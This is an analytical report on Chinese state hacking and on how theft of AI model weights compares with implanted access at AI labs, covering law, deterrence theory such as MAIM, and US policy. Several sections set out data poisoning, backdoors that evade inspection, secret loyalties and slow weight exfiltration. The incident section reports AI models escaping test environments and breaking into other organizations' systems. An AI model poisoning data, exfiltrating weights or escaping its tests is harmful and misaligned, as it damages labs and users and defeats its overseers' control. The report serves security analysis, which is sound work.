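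A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. It held its first main session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026, and spent parts of the second and third days on norms and international law, according to UNIDIR's *GM summaries* (2026). NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. A treaty could prohibit dormant access outright, but its members would need some way to check that every member had given up its access. The next meetings, in smaller thematic groups, are scheduled for December 7 to 11 (Global Partners Digital, 2026). The forum works by consensus, so either China or the United States could block a norm against pre-positioning.

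### What a government may do in response

Most of the measures the United States has taken don't require it to show that China broke international law. A state may take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, refusing visas or freezing a foreign company's assets, which lawyers call retorsion. The sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe fit this description. The FBI deleted malware from hijacked routers in the United States, and a utility can remove intruders from its own network without anyone's permission.

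The law matters more if Washington wants to do something that would normally be illegal, such as disabling government servers in China. It could justify this as a countermeasure, a proportionate response meant to make another state stop breaking the law. But Washington would have to show that China had broken a rule, which is difficult with dormant access. It would also have to show that the Chinese state was responsible. A state is automatically responsible for hacking by its intelligence services, but if a private company did the hacking, Washington would normally need to show that the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. That is a problem in the case of the Salt Typhoon contractors, because their exact relationship with the Ministry of State Security isn't public.

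Silent Train, the relay network that Lumen attributes to Volt Typhoon, ran through hacked devices in several countries, which also complicates countermeasures. If American hackers disabled a router in, say, Brazil and violated Brazil's rights, the US couldn't excuse the violation as a countermeasure against China. In Egan's view, a minor operation on the router might not violate those rights, but the Brazilian government could disagree.

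Military force is much harder to justify. Under the usual reading of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defense only against an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. CCDCOE doubts that even State B's blackout would count as an armed attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes a minority view, under which any illegal use of force may justify self-defense. Even that view would hardly cover unused access, unless there were strong signs that an attack was about to begin. A victim can also take its case to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

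Governments may find an act intolerable even if it breaks no law. The Obama administration threatened sanctions over the theft of commercial secrets, even though, according to CCDCOE, international law contains no general ban on stealing them from another country. The US could likewise penalize China for keeping access to water plants, and largely tolerate the theft of phone records, without claiming that either was illegal.

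Doing so would leave it unable to rely on countermeasures, and it might find it harder to win over allies who want a legal reason to act. Hurel and Mott advise Western governments to signal their red lines credibly, including when an operation might amount to a threat or use of force, while leaving some ambiguity. Washington may prefer to keep much of that ambiguity, because US law lets the military prepare operations in foreign networks before a war, and a clear rule against pre-positioning would apply to those preparations too.

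## Copying model weights and implanting access compared

The legal arguments over Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon depend largely on whether the hackers took something, changed something or only kept the ability to change it. The same questions would arise if hackers broke into an AI company. They might copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and leave. Or they might keep hidden access to the company's network or data center so they could alter or halt its work later.

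Security specialists sort such harms by whether they affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these terms to AI in *AI Integrity*. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, secretly altering a model breaches its integrity, and shutting down its data center makes it unavailable. Implanted access mainly threatens integrity and availability, though an intruder with enough access for sabotage can often steal things too.

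### What a copy of the weights gives the thief

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of money, and it produces files of numbers called weights. Someone who has those files and suitable software can run the model without paying to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that weights now represent billions of dollars of research and development, which makes them priority targets for state intelligence services. Some of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI labs, but few people would dispute this.

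The thief would still need computers to run the model. A very large model can take dozens of advanced chips just to hold in memory, and serving millions of users takes far more. The thief would also lack the training data and the people who will build the next version, so a single stolen copy would fall behind as the owner released better models. But the thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the owner couldn't monitor how the thief used it, as it can with customers of its own service.

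Stealing a copy of a model's weights doesn't interrupt the owner's service, so no disruption alerts the owner to the theft. Salt Typhoon's theft of call records didn't disrupt service either. Neither kind of theft can be undone. A company can change a stolen password, but it can't disable a copy of its model on someone else's computers. If it withdrew the model, only its own customers would lose access.

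A model is also more useful to a thief than a phone record, because it can do work such as writing software and looking for flaws in other people's networks. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A government that stole the models behind such discoveries might be able to repeat them and read the secrets of people who had never dealt with the AI company, even though the theft would damage nothing at the company itself.

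Competitors can get part of the benefit of stealing weights without breaking in. In distillation, they ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on its answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation captures only what the answers reveal, while stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model at once. The owner can also hinder distillation by closing suspicious accounts.

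### How long the copying would take

AI companies generally don't publish the size of their leading models. Banerjee and Aarne use the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), close to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the model's weights would take up about 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits.

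The transfer would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at one billion bits per second. It would take a little over two hours at ten times that speed and more than nine days at a tenth of it. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve these times. The files would also fit on a single large hard drive, so a company has to guard against physical theft as well.

A company can make stealing model weights much slower and easier to notice by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them. But state hackers may have plenty of time. Copying 10 terabytes over 290 days, about as long as Volt Typhoon went unnoticed in Littleton, would require an average of about 3 million bits per second, which is less than many high-definition video streams use.

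### What implanted access could affect

The consequences of implanted access depend on which part of the operation the intruder can reach.

| What the intruder can reach | Likely harm | When it would show | Whether the company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hidden behavior or bias in models trained on it | Possibly not until long after release | Yes, by removing the data and retraining, if someone finds the data |
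| Training run | Delay, wasted computing, a weaker model | Soon if the damage is crude; small inefficiencies could pass for ordinary faults | Mostly, by returning to a saved version, but the lost time is gone |
| Finished model | Anything from poor answers to secret loyalty to an outsider | At once for poor answers; perhaps never for secret loyalty | The model yes, the work it has already done often not |
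| Computing cluster | Outage, erased or corrupted files | At once for an outage; later for quiet corruption | Mostly, if the backups are safe |
| Power and cooling | Shutdown, possibly damaged equipment | Within minutes or hours | Usually, though replacing damaged equipment could take months |

**Training data** is the easiest of these to reach, because much of it comes from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as proof that such attacks already happen. The case shows that one person can tamper with training data, but bypassing a model's safeguards is much less than a foreign government controlling the model.

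Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase or situation triggers. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Assuming it also holds for a 5-trillion-parameter model, they calculate that an attacker would need to poison only about three parts in a million of the training text, even if a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned text. That assumption extrapolates far beyond the 13 billion parameters tested.

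An outsider who poisons public data can't know whether the text will survive the company's filters or affect the model as intended. An intruder inside the company could study the filters first, and could also tamper with the private data that companies use late in training to shape a model's behavior. Banerjee and Aarne suspect this private data gets less scrutiny than public data.

Attackers could sabotage **the training run** in simpler ways, such as by introducing bugs that slow it down. Banerjee and Aarne don't analyze these attacks but consider them quite plausible, especially in an intense AI race between the United States and China. Developers track a model's errors and save copies throughout training, so they would notice sudden damage and could return to an earlier copy. Small inefficiencies would be harder to recognize as sabotage, since large training runs also go wrong for innocent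 reasons.

An intruder could also swap the finished model for an altered one. Companies can detect this with a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. If the checksum of the model in use doesn't match the one on record, somebody has changed the model. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to check against.

**The computing cluster** runs everything, so an intruder who controlled it could shut down the service or erase files. Hackers may prefer to use the machines for their own work. In September 2026 Google reported that China-linked hackers were running AI on victims' computing power in cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). This also made their activity harder for outsiders to monitor, since an AI company can't see what people do with a model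 on someone else's servers.

### From degraded performance to secret loyalties

*AI Integrity*, published in June 2026, arranges the ways of tampering with a model on a spectrum. Model sabotage, its term for making a model less capable or more expensive to run, is at the mild end. Ordinary performance tests should reveal this fairly quickly.

The rest of the spectrum is "model subversion", in which the model itself serves the attacker's interests. The crudest version is a consistent political bias, such as one favoring the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive subjects, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

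A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until something triggers it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works properly until it sees a certain marking and then fails to engage the target. Testers who never showed it the marking would find nothing wrong. Examining the model's internal workings can reveal some backdoors that testing misses, but this is expensive for very large models, and attackers can design backdoors to evade it. Searching the training data may not work either. In one experiment, an AI model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the poisoning attack worked.

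The most extreme case is a secret loyalty. A model with one would pursue the attacker's interests in many different situations without needing a trigger, and would hide that it was doing so. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term threat. In June 2026 they judged that models weren't yet capable of such scheming but might be in the near future. It is also unclear whether an attacker could create such a specific loyalty by poisoning public data.

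A company that discovered any of these could withdraw the model and restore a clean version. But banks and government agencies would still be running any software the model had written for them, and someone would have to check it. AI companies also use their models to generate training data for the next ones, so a hidden behavior could pass to a successor before anyone noticed it.

Unlike Volt Typhoon's stolen passwords, a dormant backdoor in a model changes the company's product, even if it hasn't yet done any harm. Ciaran Martin's phrase "digital booby traps" would describe it well.

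### Who would tamper with a model

Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers. Governments have strategic reasons to weaken or control American AI, money, skilled staff, and a history of attacking nuclear programs and industrial controls. The main restraint is the risk of getting caught, which could lead to diplomatic consequences and retaliation.

They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, though some would be working for a government. They also consider AI systems that might tamper with their own successors, and terrorists, who would probably manage only crude attacks. They don't consider criminals leading candidates, because corrupting a model would earn much less money than stealing one or holding a company's data for ransom.

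This ranking is based on motives and abilities rather than a record of attacks. Banerjee and Aarne also thought governments were unlikely to put much effort into degrading models at the capability level they had in mind, because there was no urgent race and AI wasn't yet key to developing weapons. They expected this to change as AI became more important militarily. The NSA's warning about cryptography six months later suggests that it may already be changing.

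### Cooling controls and what Volt Typhoon sought

An attacker who only wants to stop an AI company's work could attack the building that houses its servers instead of the models. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) explains that modern AI servers use so much electricity and give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling. If the cooling failed, the servers would have to shut down or risk overheating. Their model of competition between countries treats electricity and water as resources that a country can expand for its own AI and try to degrade for a rival's.

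A data center's cooling depends on pumps and valves, and its power on breakers and backup generators. Industrial controllers run this equipment, much as they do at a water plant, so it counts as operational technology (OT). The comparison with Volt Typhoon is fairly direct, because the American agencies said the group's access might allow it to tamper with server-room cooling.

The cooling controls also hold little that a spy would want, although records of power use might reveal how much computing a company was doing, and an intruder might pass through the building's systems on the way to something else. An intruder who tried passwords on the chillers would therefore look much more like a saboteur than one who was reading files on a research server. Movement toward OT was the strongest sign of Volt Typhoon's purpose, and it would be useful evidence here too. On the cluster itself, an intruder's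 movement toward the weights would not help investigators distinguish spying from sabotage, because a spy wants to copy the weights and a saboteur might want to alter them.

Stopping an AI data center would do less immediate harm than stopping a water plant, which supplies something a town needs within hours. The AI company would lose income and its customers would lose a service, but the company might be able to move some of the work to another site. This difference will shrink as more organizations depend on AI. In a survey cited by Banerjee and Aarne, 64 percent of federal employees already used AI daily or several times a week.

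An attacker might be able to disrupt a data center without breaking into it, because its power and water often come from outside utilities. Volt Typhoon has broken into utilities across the United States. No public evidence shows that the group chose any of them because they supplied a data center. But access to a utility that does supply one could also be used to disrupt the data center, and there would be no intruder in the AI company's own network to detect.

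### Where the two acts overlap

Copying a model's weights requires permission to read the file, and altering them requires permission to write to it. A careful company can grant these permissions separately. The servers that answer customers' questions need only read permission for the finished weights. The engineers who train a model need both permissions, so an intruder with one of their accounts could steal the model or tamper with it. An intruder with an administrator's account might be able to change the permissions.

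Even an intruder who can only read a company's files can help with sabotage. *AI Integrity* opens with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company into giving up their passwords. The officers study how the company filters its training data and fill public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters will miss. The company's next coding model, trained on this text, adds subtle flaws to software when it detects that it is working on American systems, and no one at the company finds out for nine months.

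The spies in this story change nothing inside the company. They read about the filters, and the poisoning happens on public websites. An investigator who caught them in the network would see them reading internal documents and probably call it espionage. Copying the filters might look much less serious than copying the weights, but it could lead to more harm.

A stolen copy of the weights could also help an attacker prepare for sabotage. Ben Buchanan notes that hackers sometimes test an attack on a replica of the target, and stolen weights would be an exact replica. Attackers could search it for weaknesses without the owner noticing. They could also alter the copy and try to replace the original with it. So an investigator who finds that someone has copied a model can't assume that theft was the intruder's only goal.

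The two acts look most different after the company discovers them. If a thief has finished copying the weights, evicting them protects only the company's next model. But the company can still prevent all the damage an intruder was waiting to do, provided it finds every way back in and confirms that nothing has changed. It can check a finished model by comparing checksums, but if a model was in training while the intruder had access, the company may have to restore a version saved before the break-in, which requires knowing when the break-in happened.

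### Known incidents at AI labs and data centers

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government breaking into a leading AI lab's network, whether to steal weights or implant access. The same seems true of data centers, though there is one serious unconfirmed case.

In June 2025 an anonymous source said CISA believed Salt Typhoon might have compromised Digital Realty, which runs more than 300 data centers in 25 countries. Its clients include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025). An analyst quoted in the article thought such access could let the hackers monitor traffic that never crosses the open internet and may be less well protected.

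CISA declined to comment on individual companies, and Digital Realty didn't respond. According to Claims Journal (2025), two other sources said the NSA had judged the cable company Comcast a likely victim, but Comcast later said its own investigation had found no evidence of this. The agencies' lists of victims didn't always match. Digital Realty mainly provides space, power and connections for other companies' equipment, so hackers in its own network wouldn't necessarily have reached its clients' servers.

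Other states have attacked data centers more openly. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's targeting of them with drones, which took no hidden access.

There is more evidence of spying around the labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on the companies' defenses and mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that a China-aligned group had posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' passwords, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

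Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed to be 90 percent sure that Chinese spies were inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Neither company has confirmed this.

The known break-ins at AI companies in 2026 had other causes. In July, OpenAI said that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that they were testing the company's security and reached its private code. If a small firm could get that far, a state intelligence service probably could too, though reaching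 code isn't the same as reaching the weights.

Security assessments support the same conclusion. On December 4 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop hackers working for a government. Faisal writes that Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in August Anthropic had described state hackers who use new chains of unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no leading developer could stop them.

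Mehta writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, which could slow the companies' research. RAND's scale also concerns the weights, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for protecting a model's integrity, so it is harder to say how well any company would resist tampering.

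The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no government has got into an AI lab. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for at least five years, and a company might not notice that its model had been copied, because the original would still work. Some victims may also prefer not to know. One of Defense One's sources said outside lawyers had told security staff at two major American telecom companies not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon.

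## Would governments draw the same line around AI?

No government has had to answer this in public, since nobody has confirmed a state break-in at a leading AI lab. If officials reasoned as they did about the two Typhoons, they would treat copying a model as spying and hidden access as preparation for an attack. But some people would object that a copied model is too powerful to count as information, and others that it is a company's property and so not a legitimate target for spies. Some people also expect rival governments to deter each other by being able to sabotage each other's AI projects, in which case hidden access might become normal.

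### Copying as spying, implants as preparation

The argument for drawing the same line around AI follows what Lonergan and Poznansky wrote about the Typhoons. A leading American model is worth so much to China that only an enormous penalty would outweigh the gain from stealing it, and no threat can recover the files once they are stolen. The sensible response to theft is therefore better security at the labs. But if an intruder could ruin a training run and hasn't yet done so, a warning might still prevent the damage.

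When Washington and Beijing accuse each other, both treat pre-positioning for sabotage as worse than spying. Washington also has a selfish reason to tolerate the copying of AI models. American intelligence agencies presumably want to know what China's best models can do, and the surest way to find out is to get a copy and test it.

The line would in one respect be easier to apply at an AI company than at a phone company, because investigators could check whether the intruder's stolen account could change the model's files or only read them. But a training engineer's account can normally do both, so an intruder who stole an engineer's password only to copy the model would count as a saboteur.

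Even if the US government saw a difference between espionage and preparation for sabotage, the Typhoon cases give reason to doubt that it would act on it. Its responses seem to have depended less on the hackers' purpose than on the tools the government had available. After a break-in at an AI lab, officials might condemn implants more strongly than copying but still penalize whichever intruder they could identify.

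### A copied model as a capability

A thief can use a stolen AI model to carry out tasks, whereas a stolen diplomatic cable only provides information. People who stress this difference would not treat the theft of a model as ordinary spying, even if the thief changed nothing at the lab.

Several incidents in 2026 showed the kind of hacking an AI model might do. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI's models hacked another AI company in July, and that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from tests and entered other organizations' systems without permission. The companies could investigate and retrain these models, but only the thief could do that with a stolen copy, and the thief might prefer a model that breaks into systems.

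A government with such a model could run many copies to search routers and firewalls for flaws. Volt Typhoon already uses previously unknown flaws to get into American networks, so a stolen model could help it get into more. Stealing the weights would then lead to more of the pre-positioning that Washington considers a separate, more serious offense. The NSA's December warning about cryptography suggests that a stolen model could help with spying too.

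The US government already treats models partly as capabilities. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models before release and told agencies to develop benchmarks for the models' hacking abilities, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the benchmarking would be classified and that the NSA, CISA and the Treasury would help develop it within 60 days. These measures concern the release of American models rather than theft, but officials could use the results to estimate how much harm a stolen copy might do, and so decide how severely to respond.

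The Soviet theft of the American atomic bomb design in the 1940s raises a good objection to the capability view. The design was about as dangerous a capability as anyone has stolen, yet the United States prosecuted spies and did not treat the theft as a Soviet attack. Governments have long stolen weapon designs from each other and called it espionage. A supporter of the capability view could answer that the Soviet Union still needed years to build the bomb, while a stolen model works as soon as someone loads it onto enough chips.

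A thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the arguments about AI and sabotage, points out that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models. The shortage matters less to a hacking unit than to a company that wants to serve millions of customers, because the unit could do a lot of harm with far fewer chips.

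### Weights as commercial property

The United States distinguishes spying for national security from stealing a company's secrets to help its competitors, and in 2015 it got China to accept that distinction on paper. A leading model is a private company's most valuable product, so on this view Washington needs no new rule for AI. It can call the theft of model weights commercial theft and bring charges, as it did against five PLA officers in 2014.

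Official language often fits this view. Gekker and colleagues cite the National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, which made it official policy to protect American AI intellectual property from foreign spies, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA complained about Chinese firms training their models on American models' answers, even though this kind of copying didn't require a break-in.

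The American rule would be hard to apply to AI because it depends on what the thief does with the secret. If China's Ministry of State Security copied a model to help its analysts sort intercepted mail, Beijing could call that national security spying, with some support from Washington's own definition. The ministry could also give the same files to a Chinese AI company the next day. Investigators might wait to see whether a suspiciously similar product appeared, but the company could say it had only trained on the original model's answers, which it could have collected without access to the weights.

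The property view also gives little reason to object to implants, because a hidden foothold that takes nothing isn't theft. Someone who held this view would need a separate objection to implants, probably the one American officials make to Volt Typhoon, that it prepares for sabotage. They would then condemn both copying weights and planting implants, for different reasons. If Washington reasoned this way, it could not treat copying weights as tolerable espionage.

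### Rivals that can sabotage each other's AI

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a different arrangement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, its rivals would fear that the country might dominate them or lose control of the AI. The rivals would threaten to wreck the project, and if each side could wreck the other's project, neither would dare to race. The plan is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons.

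*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the threat would work. Each government spies on the other's AI projects to see whether one has become dangerous. Hendrycks has suggested that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research would count. If spies found such a project, their government would start with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that failed, it would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to do more.

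In this scheme, a government copies data to learn when to act, and hidden implants may let it act. A supporter would care less about what the hackers did than about what the victim was building, and so might accept a foothold in a company racing toward superintelligence but not one in a water plant.

Barnett and Scher, two other researchers at the same institute, study this situation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They explain that the threat works only if governments can detect and respond to a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to secretly push its AI past the permitted level. They worry that governments are slow and may not have the means of sabotage ready. Buchanan argues that hackers who want to damage a particular system usually have to get in early and study it. If a breakout takes a few months,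 a government that starts looking for a way in only after its spies report the project will probably be too late.

A government that took this plan seriously would want footholds in its rival's labs, data centers or power suppliers well before any crisis. These footholds might look a lot like Volt Typhoon's. The government could carry out some kinds of sabotage without them, such as posting poisoned training data on the public internet or firing a missile at a data center, but the plan is supposed to make missile strikes unnecessary. A foothold can deter the rival only if the rival knows about it, and the rival can then remove it.

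The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out mathematically. In the nuclear case, suppose winning is worth V, a first strike costs I to mount, and it has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be fired. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that striking pays only when

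V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I at 1 and D at 100, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success would strike for a prize worth about 12. With a 10 percent chance, it would strike only for a prize worth more than 900. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles to keep π, the attacker's chance of success, low, which is why first strikes look unattractive. In this model, the loser of a race to advanced AI could not strike back, because the winner dominates it in every domain. Deterrence must therefore happen before the race is over, which again favors a government that has already prepared its sabotage.

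Delaney doubts the loser would be so helpless. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off all outside networks, and even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead. If dozens survived, the loser could still retaliate and would have less reason to prepare sabotage in advance.

### What mutual sabotage would require

Barnett and Scher think the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see into the other's projects, could disrupt them, and had enough time to do so. AI companies would also have to keep out criminals and terrorists, who might steal a dangerous model, while remaining vulnerable to spies and saboteurs from rival governments. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have roughly this level of security now. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence, and one is that labs should not aim for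 the highest level of cybersecurity.

The balance could also weaken over time. Victims learn from each act of sabotage how to prevent the next one, so Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods would eventually fall to zero. Countries could compensate by agreeing to let each other observe their activities. The Treaty on Open Skies, for example, let its members fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. Barnett and Scher also suggest banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines, where rivals couldn't find or reach them.

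*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over a race, argues that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat and the situation would become "dangerously unstable". This complicates the usual advice to secure the labs, since better security could remove the milder options and leave the violent ones. But Washington seems unlikely to leave its labs vulnerable for the sake of a deterrence theory that China may not share.

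Abecassis checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence and thinks it fails several of them. Three are about the red line. A country must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Two are about credibility. The other side must believe that the threatening government can carry out its threat, and that it will. The last two are that the threatened harm must exceed the expected gain, and that the country under threat must take both into account when it decides what to do.

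In MIRI's critique, the red line is the weakest part of the proposal. Models get better at many things at once, and their makers often can't predict how good a new one will be at finding software flaws, so a foreign spy has little chance of predicting it. Companies also automate their research gradually, and no single day's work would obviously justify an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because governments would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

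Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. If sabotage only causes delay, a country that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance might accept the delay.

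Secret tampering could do more than delay a project. Delaney notes that China might make the military afraid to use American models by planting backdoors in them, or merely by saying that it had. Returning to a saved version doesn't help much if nobody knows which version is clean. A false claim would be easy to make, though it would lose its effect if China made it about every new model.

Other critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think powerful states may lack the foresight to act aggressively against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They add that even a country's allies would worry if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, because a loss of control would threaten the allies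 too.

Delaney later estimated about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. The inputs are one person's guesses, so the result is mostly useful for showing how many conditions the outcome depends on. The estimate covers attacks ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and Delaney considers cyberattacks much likelier because governments already treat them as normal.

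The risk of war may be the most serious objection. Barnett and Scher rate it high in this scenario, though they may not be neutral, since their institute wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. The concern extends beyond their institute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in an AI race.

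Delaney writes that if China could keep stealing the latest American weights, it might never fall far enough behind to feel that it had to sabotage anything. By that reasoning, Washington should worry less about copying than about implants, which matches the line American officials drew between espionage and preparation for sabotage in the Typhoon cases. The capability view implies that Washington should worry more about copying, because the models that would reassure China are the ones Washington least wants it to have.

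### What US policy says

No public US policy from 2025 or 2026 appears to distinguish stealing a model from implanting access. The 2024 memorandum covered AI intellectual property and infrastructure together, and in the March 2026 cyber strategy the government promised to pursue "hackers and spies" without distinguishing between them. Gekker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the government had made no clear commitments about how it would respond to an attack on American AI companies. The government may have classified plans, but these can't deter attackers who don't know about them.

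The executive order of September 29, 2026 mainly directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). It kept the existing legal definition and gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. A definition could eventually matter if Congress based penalties on it, but it wouldn't establish which attacks on AI are worse.

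On the same day, Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord, which says developers of the most advanced models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Mascellino describes controls aimed at what the companies' own models might do, such as hacking systems they weren't supposed to touch. Monitoring a model throughout training might also catch crude tampering by an outsider, but it wouldn't catch someone copying the weights. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

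Gekker and colleagues want the government to say more about foreign attackers. The experts they consulted ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority for AI security. Irregular, the security company that employs some of the paper's contributors, would benefit less directly from this strategy than from several of the paper's other recommendations.

The strategy would pair a detailed, largely classified document to guide officials with a short, deliberately vaguer public statement to warn adversaries. It would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences for both theft and sabotage. Policy researchers would first work out how severe the response should be for each kind of hostile act, including stealing weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking suppliers and coercing a lab's employees. Gekker and colleagues don't want a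 rigid public list of penalties, because officials need flexibility in cases that fit no category.

This comes closer than any existing policy to grading the two acts, but none of its examples covers access that an intruder hasn't used yet. A hidden implant might count as an attack on suppliers if it arrived in a purchased product, or it might fall under "other hostile actions". Without its own category, its status would be as uncertain as it is under the UN norm on infrastructure. Washington could add one, but the US military might then have to explain its own preparations abroad.

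Gekker and colleagues recognize other difficulties. China would probably deny responsibility, so the strategy must settle in advance how the government would act on its own conclusions about who was responsible. Publicly naming AI labs as strategic assets might also tell adversaries how valuable and vulnerable they are. And the White House would have to keep its promises even when doing so was inconvenient. It reportedly shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce, which Beijing would have noticed.

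### An invented case

Suppose that in March 2027 an American AI company discovers that an outsider has been using a training engineer's account for seven months. The account can read the stored weights of the company's best model and change the code and data for the next one, which has been training for four months and needs two more. The intruder has logged in briefly every three weeks, through hacked home routers. The logs show no large transfer, but they go back only 90 days. Nobody has found any changes to the training run.

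| Sign | What the company finds | Why a thief might do it | Why a saboteur might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence value | The account reaches weights worth billions of dollars | To copy them | To tamper with a model that many people will use |
| Data taken | Passwords, a network diagram and documents on how the company filters its training data | The filters are valuable trade secrets | Knowing the filters helps in getting poisoned data past them |
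| Movement toward control systems | The intruder reached the training cluster but never tried the cooling or power controls | The weights are on the cluster | The training run is there too |
| Dormancy | Short visits, mostly to refresh passwords | The new model will be worth more once it is finished | The access may be meant for a crisis |
| Organization responsible | A relay network that several Chinese groups share | China's spies would want the model | Its military might want to disrupt it |

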